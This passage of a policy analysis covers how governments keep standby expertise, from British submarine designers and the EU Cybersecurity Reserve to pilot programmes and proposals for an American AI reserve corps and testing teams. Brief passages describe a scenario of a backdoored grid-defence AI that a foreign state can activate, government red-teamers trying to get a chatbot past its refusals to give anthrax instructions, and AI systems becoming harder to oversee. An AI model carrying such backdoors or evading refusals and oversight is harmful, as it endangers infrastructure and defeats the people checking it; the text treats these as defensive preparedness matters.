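The British core of 200 people, spread over 18 fields, was the minimum needed to preserve the knowledge, whereas the 800 recommended for Electric Boat was the number that made the next design cheapest. A small core can therefore save a country from having to reinvent a skill but still leave it with a slow and costly expansion. RAND criticized officials for neither foreseeing the gap's effect nor allowing for it in the budget and schedule, but did not conclude that the Ministry should have avoided the gap whatever the cost.

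### Three ways to hold expertise

A *permanent core* is a small group employed full time, like the 200 British designers. It has the shortest activation time, can train newcomers, and keeps its relationships and clearances current. It also costs the most per person, about £75,000 a year for each British designer, and it fails if the staff have no demanding work between emergencies.

*Trained reservists* have other jobs and return for exercises or emergencies. Their employers pay most of their wages, so the sponsor can afford many more of them. The method works best where the ordinary job is close to the emergency task, as it is for a hospital nurse in a medical reserve. It works less well where the two differ. The yard at Barrow, for example, built surface ships to fill the gap between submarines, which kept some designers employed, but they learned little about submarines from the work.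 When the Astute work began, some of the few remaining designers were still working on two ship projects.

Under a *paid retainer*, a company promises a set amount of help for a fee. The sponsor does not have to recruit or manage anyone, and it can draw on people who handle real cases every week. However, the sponsor does not control who comes or what else they are doing.

These methods work best together. Reservists and contractors need someone who knows the plan, can judge their work and can give them access to the right systems. A permanent core team can fill this role.

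### The EU Cybersecurity Reserve

The European Union uses retainers to prepare for serious cyberattacks. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, made up of services from private companies that investigate attacks and help restore systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs the reserve. The companies must show that they are trustworthy and competent, and the people they send must hold a security clearance if a member state requires it.

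A hospital or power company can call on the reserve only through its national cyber-crisis authority or incident response team. The request must explain the likely damage, the help needed and the steps already taken. EU institutions and some non-EU countries in the Digital Europe funding programme can also ask for help. Member states must receive a decision within 48 hours, but full activation takes longer because the responders still have to gain access to an unfamiliar network and work out what has happened to it.

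In August 2025, the European Commission assigned ENISA 36 million euros to run the EU Cybersecurity Reserve for three years, or 12 million a year. If a specialist costs 200,000 euros a year (a plausible figure chosen for illustration), this would pay for 60 full-time specialists, about two per member state. A team that size might handle several serious attacks in a year, but it would be very small for an attack that hit most of the continent in the same week.

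If a quiet year leaves some of the promised hours unused, the companies can use them to help organisations prevent attacks or prepare to respond to them. The fee then buys something useful even if no emergency comes, whereas much of the money spent on idle vaccine plants was wasted. This work could also shorten activation, since responders who have tested a hospital's network will find their way around it faster during an attack. The hours are difficult to schedule, because any used in the spring are unavailable for an emergency in the autumn, but if the companies wait until the last month, they may have too many left to use well.

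The companies in the reserve also have other customers. A large attack could hit those customers at the same time as the governments that hold the retainers, and a company may have promised the same few experts to both. The Act ranks competing requests by criteria such as the severity of the attack, the importance of the organisation and the risk that the damage will spread across borders, but this does not increase the number of responders.

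Reservists may also be unavailable in a large emergency because their regular employers need them. During an epidemic, a nurse on a medical reserve list may already be working double shifts in a full hospital. Suppose 80 of 100 reservists would respond to a local emergency, but only 30 would respond to one that also affected their employers. A planner who needs 60 people in the larger emergency would have to train 200, and an exercise held in normal times would not reveal the shortage.

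A sponsor can reduce the risk by asking employers to agree in advance to release named people, by forbidding contractors to promise the same team twice, and by recruiting from places or industries that are unlikely to be hit together. Help from an ally also depends on what else the ally is doing. RAND advised Britain in 2005 that sharing designers with the United States would sustain Britain's core of submarine designers only if the two countries' programmes were at different stages, which they were not at the time.

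## Pilot programmes and the decision to expand or stop

A sponsor who doubts whether a programme will work at all usually begins with a pilot, a small version that it can later expand, change or stop. A pilot can provide evidence about whether to expand. It can also assemble the staff, supervisors, suppliers and procedures from which a larger programme can grow. Some pilots do only one of these things.

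*From Proof of Concept to Scalable Policies* (Banerjee, Banerji and colleagues, 2016) describes an anti-corruption reform piloted in the Indian state of Bihar, in almost 3,000 village councils covering 33 million people. Local officials lobbied against the reform because it threatened their illicit income, and the state government cancelled it before researchers had finished the household survey that could prove its effect. The results later showed that corruption had fallen, and most other Indian states took up the reform.

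In June 2009, the education charity Pratham was running a reading programme in about 40,000 schools in Bihar, with the support of state officials. The programme was already this large while researchers were still finding out whether its method worked when ordinary schoolteachers used it, and it mostly did not.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

A pilot's result can also disappear when a different organisation takes over. In several countries, schools had raised test scores cheaply by hiring extra teachers on short contracts, which they could decline to renew if a teacher did badly. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, tested whether the Kenyan government could do the same. They randomly assigned 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces to three groups of 64. One group could hire a contract teacher through the local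 branch of World Vision, an international charity, and another through the education ministry. The third group got no extra teacher. The two hiring programmes used identical contracts and ran on the same timetable, from June 2010 to October 2011.

Scores in the charity's schools rose by about 0.18 standard deviations, enough to lift an average pupil to about the 57th percentile. Scores in the ministry's schools hardly changed. The size of the gap depends on how the analysis adjusts for earlier scores, which happened to be higher in the ministry's schools.

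| Gain over schools with no extra teacher (standard deviations) | Charity | Ministry | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final scores only | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for schools' earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Each school compared with its own past | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

Bold and colleagues prefer the adjusted figures, which is reasonable because they found no sign that anyone had tampered with the random draw. But the gap of 0.16 is marginally significant, so the trial is only moderate evidence that the ministry did worse.

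The ministry was the weaker manager. It paid salaries three months late on average, compared with two months for the charity, and 85 per cent of its teachers reported a monitoring visit to their school, compared with 96 per cent of the charity's. The expansion may have done more damage. In October 2010, four months into the trial, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The teachers' union sued and organised a national strike, and in September 2011 the government gave all 18,000 permanent jobs. Teachers in the trial were not part of that settlement, yet almost 40 per cent of those in the ministry's group believed the union represented them, compared with 15 per cent in the charity's group. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about contract renewal. The gap in results was about half as large where the ministry's teachers had no recorded contact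 with the union or the 18,000 contract teachers, although that contact was not randomly assigned.

The early hiring also made the pilot much less useful as evidence. Political pressure from outside the ministry forced the expansion a year before the final tests, so the results could not affect it. The trial had tested different versions of the contract to help design the national programme. In the ministry's group, the best version combined higher pay, central hiring and training for the parents' committees that oversaw the teacher. It raised scores by 0.53 standard deviations, but the national programme left out the training. J-PAL's *The Effect of a Contract Teacher Program Scale-up on Student Learning*, a summary from a research network that runs such trials, concludes that the government needed central control to make the programme work. That conclusion relies heavily on results from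 the best version, which only four schools tried.

### How far to trust a small trial

Other research also suggests that programmes tend to have larger effects in early pilots than after they expand. Banerjee and colleagues cite a review of more than 400 trials, in which programmes run by charities or researchers had larger effects than those run by governments. They also cite 111 trials of an American scheme that told households how their energy use compared with their neighbours'. The first ten trials showed larger savings than the later ones, partly because the first power companies and customers to take part were unusual.

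A pilot can also make a programme look worse than it is. When Indonesia tested identity cards for families entitled to subsidised rice, only 30 per cent of the intended households received one. In the national programme almost everyone got a card, because the government changed how it sent the cards out. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that governments might not use their regular delivery systems for a pilot.

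A small pilot may also not threaten anyone enough to provoke opposition, so a sponsor cannot learn from it how strong the opposition to a full programme would be. The Bihar reform was large enough to provoke that opposition, and its opponents ended it. A sponsor can reduce these errors by having the eventual operator run the pilot, with its ordinary staff and procedures, in a few districts of a wider programme.

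### Teaching at the right level

Indian teachers must cover a demanding syllabus, and children who fall behind in the early years rarely catch up. Pratham's reading programme groups children by what they can already do, whatever their age, and teaches them from there. The programme eventually worked in government schools, after its designers had changed almost everything except this central idea.

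In the first trial, which ran in two cities from 2001 to 2004, assistants hired and trained by Pratham took struggling pupils out of class for two hours a day. Test scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations. Pratham then switched to village volunteers, who were cheaper. In a second trial, children who came to the volunteers' classes learned to read much faster, but only 17 per cent of eligible children came. The programme reached 33 million children within two years without any visible effect on national test results.

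Pratham needed the schools to reach the rest. In trials in Bihar and Uttarakhand between 2008 and 2010, giving teachers the materials had no effect, nor did training them to use the materials. Volunteers holding evening classes in Bihar still got good results, as did government teachers in a one-month summer camp, where children who attended gained about 0.4 standard deviations. The teachers could evidently do the work, but they did not do it during the school year. Observers found at most 10 per cent of classes in Bihar grouped by level, and teachers said they had to finish the syllabus.

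Pratham and the state of Haryana therefore changed how the schools were organised. The state set aside an extra hour each day, and children moved to different rooms according to their level. Government supervisors spent 15 to 20 days teaching classes with the method before they trained and monitored teachers. In a trial of 400 schools in 2012–13, more than 90 per cent of the schools using the programme grouped their pupils by level, and Hindi scores rose by 0.15 standard deviations. A second version sent Pratham's own staff and volunteers into schools in Uttar Pradesh for 50 days a year, and raised scores by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations.

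By 2016, the camps had reached just over 200,000 children and the teacher-led version almost 5 million, about 25 times as many. The camps had more than four times the effect on each child. But if the trial results held everywhere, which nobody has measured, the teacher-led version would have produced several times as much learning in total. A sponsor choosing which version to expand should therefore compare what each would achieve at the size it can reach.

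Banerjee and colleagues count five trials between the idea and a policy that governments could run. Some of the researchers worked for Pratham or were its long-standing partners, so they were not independent, but they reported the failures in detail. Those failures were useful because the researchers had also recorded what happened in classrooms. Test scores alone would have shown that the programme failed in Bihar's schools, but not that teachers had never put it into practice.

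### Staged finance in venture capital

Investors in new companies often have to decide whether to expand or stop. A venture capital fund rarely gives a start-up all the money it will need up front. An early round may pay for a prototype to test whether the technology works. The next may test whether customers will buy the product, and later rounds may test whether the company can grow without losing money on every sale.

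When a funding round runs out, a start-up's founders have to persuade investors to pay again, so an investor can end its involvement by doing nothing. McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow note in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* that funding agreements often set out milestones as well. By contrast, once a public pilot programme has staff and beneficiaries, its budget usually continues until somebody acts to end it.

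Paul Gompers studied 794 companies in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995). Investors reviewed their decisions more often when a company had few physical assets or worked in a field that spent heavily on research. Such companies leave little to sell if they fail, and outsiders find their progress hard to judge.

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (2014), by William Kerr, Ramana Nanda and Matthew Rhodes-Kropf, explains why investors need the power to stop funding a company. In a large American sample, more than half of the investments lost money, while about 6 per cent produced roughly half of the total returns. Investors could not reliably tell in advance which these would be. At one successful firm, the partners' initial scores for start-ups had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the companies' eventual performance. The investors did well by testing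 companies cheaply and stopping early. The price that the next investor would pay also gave them an outside estimate of a company's worth, which a public sponsor lacks.

### Whether a project without a clear end is an option

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, argue that many staged projects are not options. Unlike the holder of a share option, a company developing a new technology influences the result by its own work and has no market price to consult. If the product fails in one market, the team can try another, and if it misses a technical target, the team can ask for another year. No result can prove that the project would never succeed, and no expiry date forces a decision.

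People inside an organisation also disagree about when to stop. An executive with 20 projects is "holding the option" and can drop one fairly easily, while a manager whose career depends on a single project is, in Adner and Levinthal's phrase, "being the option". At one technology company, managers spoke of a "death row" of projects that everyone had agreed to end but that were repeatedly allowed to continue.

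The value of a staged plan depends on the sponsor's willingness to stop. The invented programme that was worth 29.6 with a pilot would be worth −60 to a government that would never stop it. Adner and Levinthal conclude that a sponsor who wants the benefits of an option must fix the project's goals, limits and deadline at the start. They acknowledge that a strict deadline can end a project just as it produces a useful result that nobody was looking for.

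McGrath and colleagues reply that abandonment is only one form of flexibility. A sponsor can also change a project's size, redirect it, or put its results to another use. Criteria fixed at the start reflect what people knew before they had learned anything from the project. They see a failure to stop as a fault of management, and their remedies include public spending limits, minimum targets, regular evaluation, and separating the people who start a project from those who judge it.

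One company planned a large, irreversible investment in services using Bluetooth, a short-range wireless technology. McGrath, who co-wrote the account of this case, helped the team start instead with small markets where customers would pay for the technology as it already was. The company later closed the venture and moved the work into an existing business, which was easier because it had spent less.

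In their rejoinder, *Real options and real tradeoffs* (2004), Adner and Levinthal rightly object that their critics treat a strategic trade-off as only a problem of implementation. Separating the people who judge a project from those who manage it makes stopping easier, but it does not tell the judges whether a disappointing project deserves another year. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, adds that escalation can be rational once costs are sunk. Suppose a project worth 12 needs another 10 to finish. Paying is sensible, however much the sponsor has already spent. If the project then needs another 10 in each of the next two years, each payment is defensible on the forecast at the time, but the sponsor has spent 30 on top of the earlier costs for a project worth 12.

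Some open-ended projects can still be treated as options. Pratham changed its staff, timetable and partners, and a strict rule to stop after the failures of 2008–10 would have ended a programme that later worked. But its aim did not change, and it kept testing children against that aim. A sponsor can often do the same by fixing the purpose, the measure of success and the total budget while leaving the method open. If the purpose may also change, an option valuation is unreliable, and the sponsor should set a sum it is willing to lose.

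The argument for staged investment is stronger than the evidence on how firms perform. *Real Options Logic Revisited*, a study of product innovation, found that firms that committed resources in sequence had higher sales of new products. Neither starting with a small commitment nor moving resources between projects had a direct effect. This supports dividing a project into stages, but a small first commitment does not seem to be enough by itself.

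### Options that nobody exercises

A sponsor can also fail to expand a pilot when it should. Expansion may require a new law, substantial new money and an admission that earlier policy was wrong, while continuing the pilot requires only a little new money. Officials who expand a programme that turns out to be unnecessary will have to justify the spending, but if they wait too long, they can say that the evidence was still uncertain.

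Waiting for certainty is often a mistake. Suppose expansion costs 100, is worth 300 if the need is real, and will come too late if the sponsor waits to find out. Expansion is then worthwhile whenever the chance of need is above one in three. If a sponsor always expands at that threshold, the expansion will turn out to be unneeded two times out of three, and each time critics will call the money wasted. Few officials will accept that record unless someone has agreed to the rule beforehand.

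A *trigger* is such a rule. A useful trigger specifies the measurement, the threshold, who must respond, how soon, and with what money. "Expand if the results are promising" specifies none of these. Pratham's sponsors could have written, for example, that a state would extend the programme if 80 per cent of classes were grouping pupils and reading scores had risen by at least 0.1 standard deviations after a year. Legislators can also write triggers into law, including conditional rules for AI.

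Triggers fail in predictable ways. The people who supply the measurement may want a particular answer, the danger may appear somewhere nobody is measuring, or the number may cross the threshold for an irrelevant reason. A *review date* gives officials a second chance to notice these failures. It works best with a default that takes effect if nobody makes a decision. Funding for a doubtful pilot might end on that date unless officials renew it, while a reserve against a rare disaster might continue unless they cancel it, because a year without a disaster is weak evidence that the reserve is unnecessary.

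*Independent reviewers* can help with both kinds of failure because they neither run the project nor pay for its expansion. They need access to the raw results, enough expertise to understand them, and some power, such as a rule that the sponsor must publish its reasons if it rejects their advice. They may still lack evidence, as the American auditors of idle vaccine plants found.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

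London's flood defences are an example of using measurements to time investments decades ahead. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from tidal surges since the early 1980s. Rising seas will eventually make it inadequate, but nobody knows when. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, planned for a rise of about 90 centimetres by 2100 and also considered an extreme case of 2.7 metres. Building a barrier for the extreme case now might prove unnecessary, but waiting too long could leave London exposed.

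The agency's plan, published in 2012, therefore sets out several routes. It begins with maintaining and improving the defences, then raises the river walls, and later either upgrades the barrier or replaces it. Staff track ten indicators, including sea level, surge height, river flow, the condition of the defences and how often the barrier closes. They review the indicators every five years and revise the plan every ten. Planners also keep land free beside the river for future defences. The cost of keeping that land and monitoring the indicators is the option's premium, and the cost of the later building work is its exercise cost.

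The trigger must come well before the defences become inadequate, because a new barrier takes a long time to plan and build. Suppose, with invented figures, that the present barrier is safe until the sea has risen another 40 centimetres, and that a replacement takes 25 years. If the sea rises 8 millimetres a year, it will rise 20 centimetres in that time, so work should begin once it has risen 20 centimetres. At 12 millimetres a year it would rise 30 centimetres, so work should begin after only 10. If the rise sped up to 12 millimetres a year only after the sea had risen 15 centimetres, the new barrier would be about four years late even if work began immediately. The agency therefore has to monitor how fast the sea is rising as well as its level.

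The reviews have already changed the timetable. In its 2023 update, the agency brought forward the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also set dates of 2040 for deciding what to do about the barrier and 2070 for having the chosen solution in place.

The number of barrier closures shows why people must interpret a trigger. Engineers regard about 50 closures a year as the most that the barrier can safely manage. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, but mostly to relieve flooding from heavy rain upstream, not to hold back the sea. An automatic rule might have led to an order for a new barrier after one wet winter.

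The plan suits a slowly growing danger that gauges can measure years before it becomes serious, but it does not commit the money for the largest step. The government in 2040 will still have to choose to fund a very expensive project, mainly for the benefit of people living after 2070.

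## AI specialists and model-testing teams that can be called up

In an AI emergency, a government might have only days to find people who can work out what a system is doing and how to stop it, whereas London's planners should get decades of warning from sea-level records. *Building AI Surge Capacity* (O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, November 2025), a report by the Institute for Law & AI and two other research groups, examined whether the American government could borrow such people from outside.

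The researchers interviewed current and former officials, consulted outside experts and compared federal hiring laws. They also wrote seven scenarios to identify the skills an emergency would require. In one, power grid operators suspect that the AI system defending their network contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a foreign state can switch on. Specialists would have to search the system's logs, probe the model for the trigger and design a way for people to override the system, while the operators decided whether to shut it down.

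The legal analysis is the strongest part because the rules are public. The estimate of where specialists work is weaker because companies are reluctant to describe their staff, and interviewees said that even the government has no full list of its own cleared AI security experts. The estimate also covers only US citizens, because others cannot obtain a security clearance, although most AI specialists with doctorates in the United States were born abroad.

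### Where American expertise sits

Most of the specialists work outside government. The leading AI companies employ hundreds of safety and security researchers, who know the newest systems because they help build them. Federal expertise is spread across small teams. One interviewee described the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the government's leading group for assessing AI, and it had slightly over 20 staff in late 2025. O'Brien and colleagues sort the skills needed in a crisis into eight categories, so a team of that size would average fewer than three people per category.

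Federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and RAND, are probably the easiest outside source to call on. The centres already have government contracts and many staff with clearances, but too few AI specialists to meet the whole need. Universities have researchers who own no shares in AI companies, though few of them have worked in an emergency. Non-profit groups such as METR, which designs tests for advanced models, have relevant skills but small staffs.

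The scarcest specialists are people who understand both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity. Interviewees said these people are often essential because they can translate between other specialists, who would not have time to develop a common language during a crisis. A government can reduce this problem by having AI researchers and biologists work together before a crisis.

### Why hiring takes months

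The researchers looked for faster routes than ordinary federal recruitment, which involves public advertisements and competitive assessment. Three of these routes looked the most useful, but the researchers found that even the faster routes routinely take three to six months.

| Route | Who can come | Main obstacle | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded centres, but not companies | The agency and the employer must negotiate an agreement | Either side can pay, or they can share the cost |
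| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Anyone | The person may not do the work of regular staff, and the agency must check this | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or unpaid |
| Appointment under Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring | Usually anyone | The rules differ by type of job, and some appointments last only 30–60 days | The government pays everything, on its normal scale |

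The estimate of three to six months is best supported for loans, which can take up to a year. A Schedule A appointment for a critical need might take only weeks. New arrivals must then get building passes, computers and network accounts, which normally takes a few more weeks. Hiring teams are also often short-staffed and may struggle to judge an AI researcher's ability, especially if the researcher has no advanced degree.

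Getting a security clearance can take longer than hiring. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months and often a year or more, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, colleagues and neighbours. An interim clearance can save several months, but some agencies restrict its holders so heavily that they can do little useful work. Agencies also have different rules on past drug use, and an agency may take weeks or months to accept a clearance granted by another.

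Shareholdings are a further obstacle, because AI companies often pay staff partly in shares or rights to future shares. An employee who advised the government on whether to withdraw a model from use could affect the value of their own holdings. Conflict-of-interest rules guard against this, but few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. The rules also restrict later work, including advising their old employer on matters they handled in government.

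The government can relax some of these restrictions by appointing people as *special government employees*, who serve no more than 130 days a year. It can also keep these appointees away from particular documents and decisions. Contractors avoid most of the rules on personal holdings, but the agency must still prevent their company from gaining an unfair advantage. Lawyers would need to settle these arrangements in advance to avoid losing time in an emergency.

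### The proposed reserve corps

O'Brien and colleagues' main proposal is a National AI Reserve Corps that would complete most of these steps in advance. A permanent office would choose specialists from companies, universities and other organisations, check their financial interests and obtain their clearances. Members would keep their ordinary jobs until the government called them up for days or weeks as special government employees. They would have the same kind of job protection as military reservists.

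The corps would train with federal agencies in simulated crises, perhaps twice a year. Former officials warned that civilian reserves are especially prone to confusion over who is in charge, because members come from organisations that have never worked together. Holding the exercises alongside major AI conferences would make them easier to attend.

The choice of host agency could affect recruitment. The White House has prestige, but a new president might end the programme. The Department of Homeland Security has experience of emergencies, but several researchers at leading AI companies said they would be less willing to join a corps it ran.

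A corps need not be expensive. Running one with 200 members would cost about $5 million a year, assuming each member trained for ten days at the 2025 consultant pay limit, with $3,000 for travel, and an office of 15 people cost $200,000 per head. Clearing the members would cost at least another $1 million, since an agency pays more than $5,000 for a first Top Secret clearance. Employing 200 leading researchers full time would cost $200 million a year at $1 million each, and top researchers at AI companies can earn more than that.

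Using the earlier figures for the invented standby reserve, a 3 per cent yearly chance and $2 billion a month, a corps costing $5 million a year would pay for itself if it had a 0.8 chance of working and saved about three days. With a 0.3 chance, it would need to save just over eight days. Cost is therefore a weak objection to the corps. The greater danger is that officials would rely on members who did not come, and delay looking for other help.

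### Retainer contracts

Companies and research organisations could instead supply specialists under contracts signed in advance. Under a "zero-hour" arrangement, experts obtain their clearances and passes beforehand, then bill only for the hours they work. The US disaster agency, FEMA, already signs advance contracts of this kind for goods and services. The government could also sign up several companies and have them compete for each task as it arises. Such agreements generally take months to set up, but the government can then issue orders quickly.

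A zero-hour contract costs little in a quiet year because it pays nothing for availability, but that also gives the company little reason to keep its best people free. The EU Cybersecurity Reserve instead pays for hours in advance. An AI retainer could do the same, with any unused hours going to exercises or model testing.

Contractors also need capable officials to oversee them. A contractor may diagnose a fault and propose a remedy, but under federal rules only government employees can make decisions on the government's behalf, and they must know enough to question the contractor's advice. An agency without its own AI experts could therefore hire a large team of contractors and still be unable to use it properly.

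### Whether any government has created a corps

No government appears to have an operating AI reserve corps, though the United States has come closest. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the federal personnel office 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of specialists from outside government. The deadline passed on 3 October, apparently with no announcement that the reserve had members.

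The order required officials only to begin work, and it set no size, budget or rules for calling people up. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* warns that the reserve lacks the funding and legal basis to survive a change of administration. The group wants Congress to create a reserve of cleared experts through the annual defence bill.

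NSCAI, a federal commission on AI and national security, proposed a civilian National Reserve Digital Corps. Later, in March 2026, the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* proposed a "Tech Force Reserve" whose members would not have to interrupt their private careers. The existing Tech Force is a hiring programme aimed mainly at people early in their careers, as the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* explains.

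Hiring programmes can recruit a useful number of people, but those people may not stay. An earlier federal campaign recruited about 250 people in the year to October 2024. The Department of Homeland Security hired roughly 50 for its own AI Corps in 2024, and some have since left.

### Testing teams as warm standby

A government can also employ a permanent team that tests AI models. In the terms used for vaccine plants, this is warm standby, because the team works every day, but on a smaller scale than an emergency might require. The UK AI Security Institute is the leading example. When a reporter visited in May 2026, four of its experts were trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making anthrax, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

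This work is useful even if no emergency comes. The institute tests leading systems before and after release, and developers use the results to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. Its staff also practise skills they would need in a crisis, such as getting past a model's refusals and judging how dangerous its answers are.

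A government can also learn from testing whether danger is growing, which it cannot learn from an idle vaccine plant. The AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, so it can compare a new model with earlier ones. A test result could trigger a call-up of reservists.

Routine testing only partly prepares a team for an emergency. In the power grid scenario, specialists would have to investigate a system already in use, possibly with incomplete logs and an attacker still active. Like the American vaccine plants that had made only small trial batches, a testing team might find the real task much harder than its usual work. Exercises on running systems with power companies or hospitals would reveal some of these difficulties.

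### The British and American testing bodies

Since O'Brien and colleagues described the American center, it has lost senior staff and changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
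|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget, 2026 | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | The largest testing team of any government-backed AI body, as of December 2025 | Slightly over 20 in late 2025, with departures since |
| Access to unreleased models | Tests leading systems before release, in partnership with developers | Depends on voluntary cooperation |

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) describes the British team. Many of the team's members previously worked at OpenAI or Google.

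American access is harder to judge because several agencies are involved. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in a new voluntary testing programme and wants access to all AI models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency's deputy director would not name the companies taking part. The NSA may have considerable testing capacity of its own, but secrecy makes this impossible to assess from outside.

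In April 2026, CAISI's director lost the job within days of starting, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now also acting director. The center has stopped publishing its research, so outside experts cannot check its recent methods or results. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

The center's line of command is also less clear. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information. Two former officials later told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others expect the connection to bring the center more influence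 and money.

Some in Congress and the administration support more money for the center. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a congressional hearing in January that the center "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). In June, a House committee advanced a bill to give the center a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A separate draft bill would authorise $100 million a year for three years, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance website. Congress would still have to pass the bill and then appropriate the money.

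Raising CAISSI's budget to the British level would cost another $70 million a year. Using the invented figures above for the reserve corps, and assuming a 0.8 chance that the larger budget works, the increase would pay for itself if it brought an effective response forward by about six weeks. This calculation excludes the value of the team's daily work. But money alone would not provide stable leadership or persuade companies to share unreleased models.

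### How quickly a testing team becomes out of date

A testing team needs four things before an emergency, and they go stale at different rates. The periods below are rough judgements, not measurements.

| What the team needs | Time before it goes stale | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements giving access to models | A few months, or until the next major release | A new model may need new terms, accounts and security checks |
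| Secure computing | Two to three years | The machines still work but become too small or slow for newer models |
| Working test suites | Three to twelve months | Models outgrow the tasks or change in ways the tests miss |
| Staff who know the newest systems | Six to twelve months without relevant work | Models and tools change, and experienced people leave |

All four have to be ready at once. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being ready, independently of the others, the team would have everything it needed only about 66 per cent of the time. A government that bought the computers but neglected the tests could get misleading results.

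Computing lasts the longest, but choosing a supplier under ordinary federal purchasing rules can take up to two years, according to O'Brien and colleagues, by which time the chosen technology may be out of date. A government should therefore buy some secure computing in advance and arrange to rent more, provided the supplier can protect an unreleased model.

Test methods can fail even when the software still runs. In May 2026, the AI Security Institute published a post asking whether AI systems would become harder to oversee. If they do, a method that revealed dangerous behaviour in last year's models may miss the same behaviour in a new one. Staff could mistake the lack of a warning for a sign that the model is safe unless they regularly check that the method still detects problems they have planted on purpose.

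Governments can share part of the cost of keeping up. In June 2026 the institute released some of its evaluation software, and it has agreed to work with Australia's AI safety institute on testing methods. Another country could use the software to start a team more cheaply, but it would still need its own access to models and people who can interpret the results, even if AI agents ran many of the tests.

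### Borrowing staff from the companies under examination

The people who know a model best usually work for the company that made it. If a fault in the model causes an emergency, the company will want them at the same time as the government does. Rival companies may also refuse to release their specialists if they fear that their own models have the same fault.

Turnout therefore depends partly on where members work. Suppose a reserve of 200 has 120 members from AI companies and 80 from elsewhere, and a quarter of the first group and three-quarters of the second respond to an industry-wide emergency. Of the 90 people who respond, 60 are from outside the companies. Job protection would stop employers from punishing employees who left to serve, but employers would still need them just as much.

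Independence is a separate problem. An employee who expects to return to a company has reason to avoid a finding that would expose the company to lawsuits or force it to withdraw a product. The company may also gain from sending people, since visibly helping with the response could limit the damage to its reputation. A rival's employee could be biased against the company, or learn its commercial secrets during the investigation.

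Company staff should be involved, because they may be the only people who know how the developer trained the model or which safeguards it added. They can explain the system, retrieve records and carry out repairs, while people without a stake in the company should decide what to test and judge the results. Officials can also ask two groups to repeat an important test separately.

Former company employees are a useful compromise. They have recent experience and don't expect to return to their old jobs, though some may still own shares. Their knowledge also goes out of date, so a testing team must keep recruiting. These staffing choices don't protect an investigation from political pressure, so it is important for government bodies, as well as companies, to publish their methods and results.

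### Applying the readiness tests

| Test | Reservists | Testing staff | Access to models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the government pay for beforehand? | Vetting, clearances, exercises and a small office | Salaries, secure computing and test suites | Little money, but agreements, technical connections and trust |
| How fast does it decay? | Skills stay current at work, but contacts and availability can change within months | Within six to twelve months without relevant work | At the next major release, or at once if a company withdraws |
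| Does ordinary work keep it in practice? | It maintains technical skills, but not teamwork with officials | Yes for testing, less so for investigating a system in use | Yes, if the team tests every major model |
| How long does activation take? | Days if everything is ready, and otherwise three to six months or more | Hours or days | Hours if a connection exists, and otherwise possibly weeks of negotiation |

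Reservists are the cheapest of the three to keep in large numbers, but they are useful only if a permanent team can direct them. It would therefore be sensible to first fund a testing team large enough to work on several models at once, then recruit a reserve mainly from people whose employers are unlikely to need them in the week they are called up. An unannounced call-up would show how many reservists could come.

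Access to a company's model is the hardest part to secure with money. A company that cooperates during routine testing may hesitate when an investigation could lead to a recall or a lawsuit, which is when the government most needs to see the model. Frequent testing keeps the technical connection working, but only an enforceable agreement or a legal power can keep it open if the company objects.

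## Legal powers, reporting duties and emergency plans for AI

A government that wants to inspect a model over a company's objection needs a law that allows it, and passing one can take years. Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023, according to "Radical Optionality", Winter and Bullock's April 2026 essay on building the ability to regulate very powerful AI before deciding whether to use that ability.

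The essay rests on four assumptions. The first is that *transformative AI*, which would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, may arrive within ten years. The second is that nobody knows what such systems will do or how best to govern them. The third is that AI's military importance will eventually make some government oversight necessary. The fourth is that building competent oversight takes years, and the slow pace of federal hiring and security clearance supports this. If a government could hire experts and write good rules within weeks, someone could accept the first three assumptions and still do nothing today.

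| Measure | What Winter and Bullock propose | Reason to start early |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Companies publish their safety policies and send sensitive details to a federal office; audits follow later | Officials need practice in handling the information securely |
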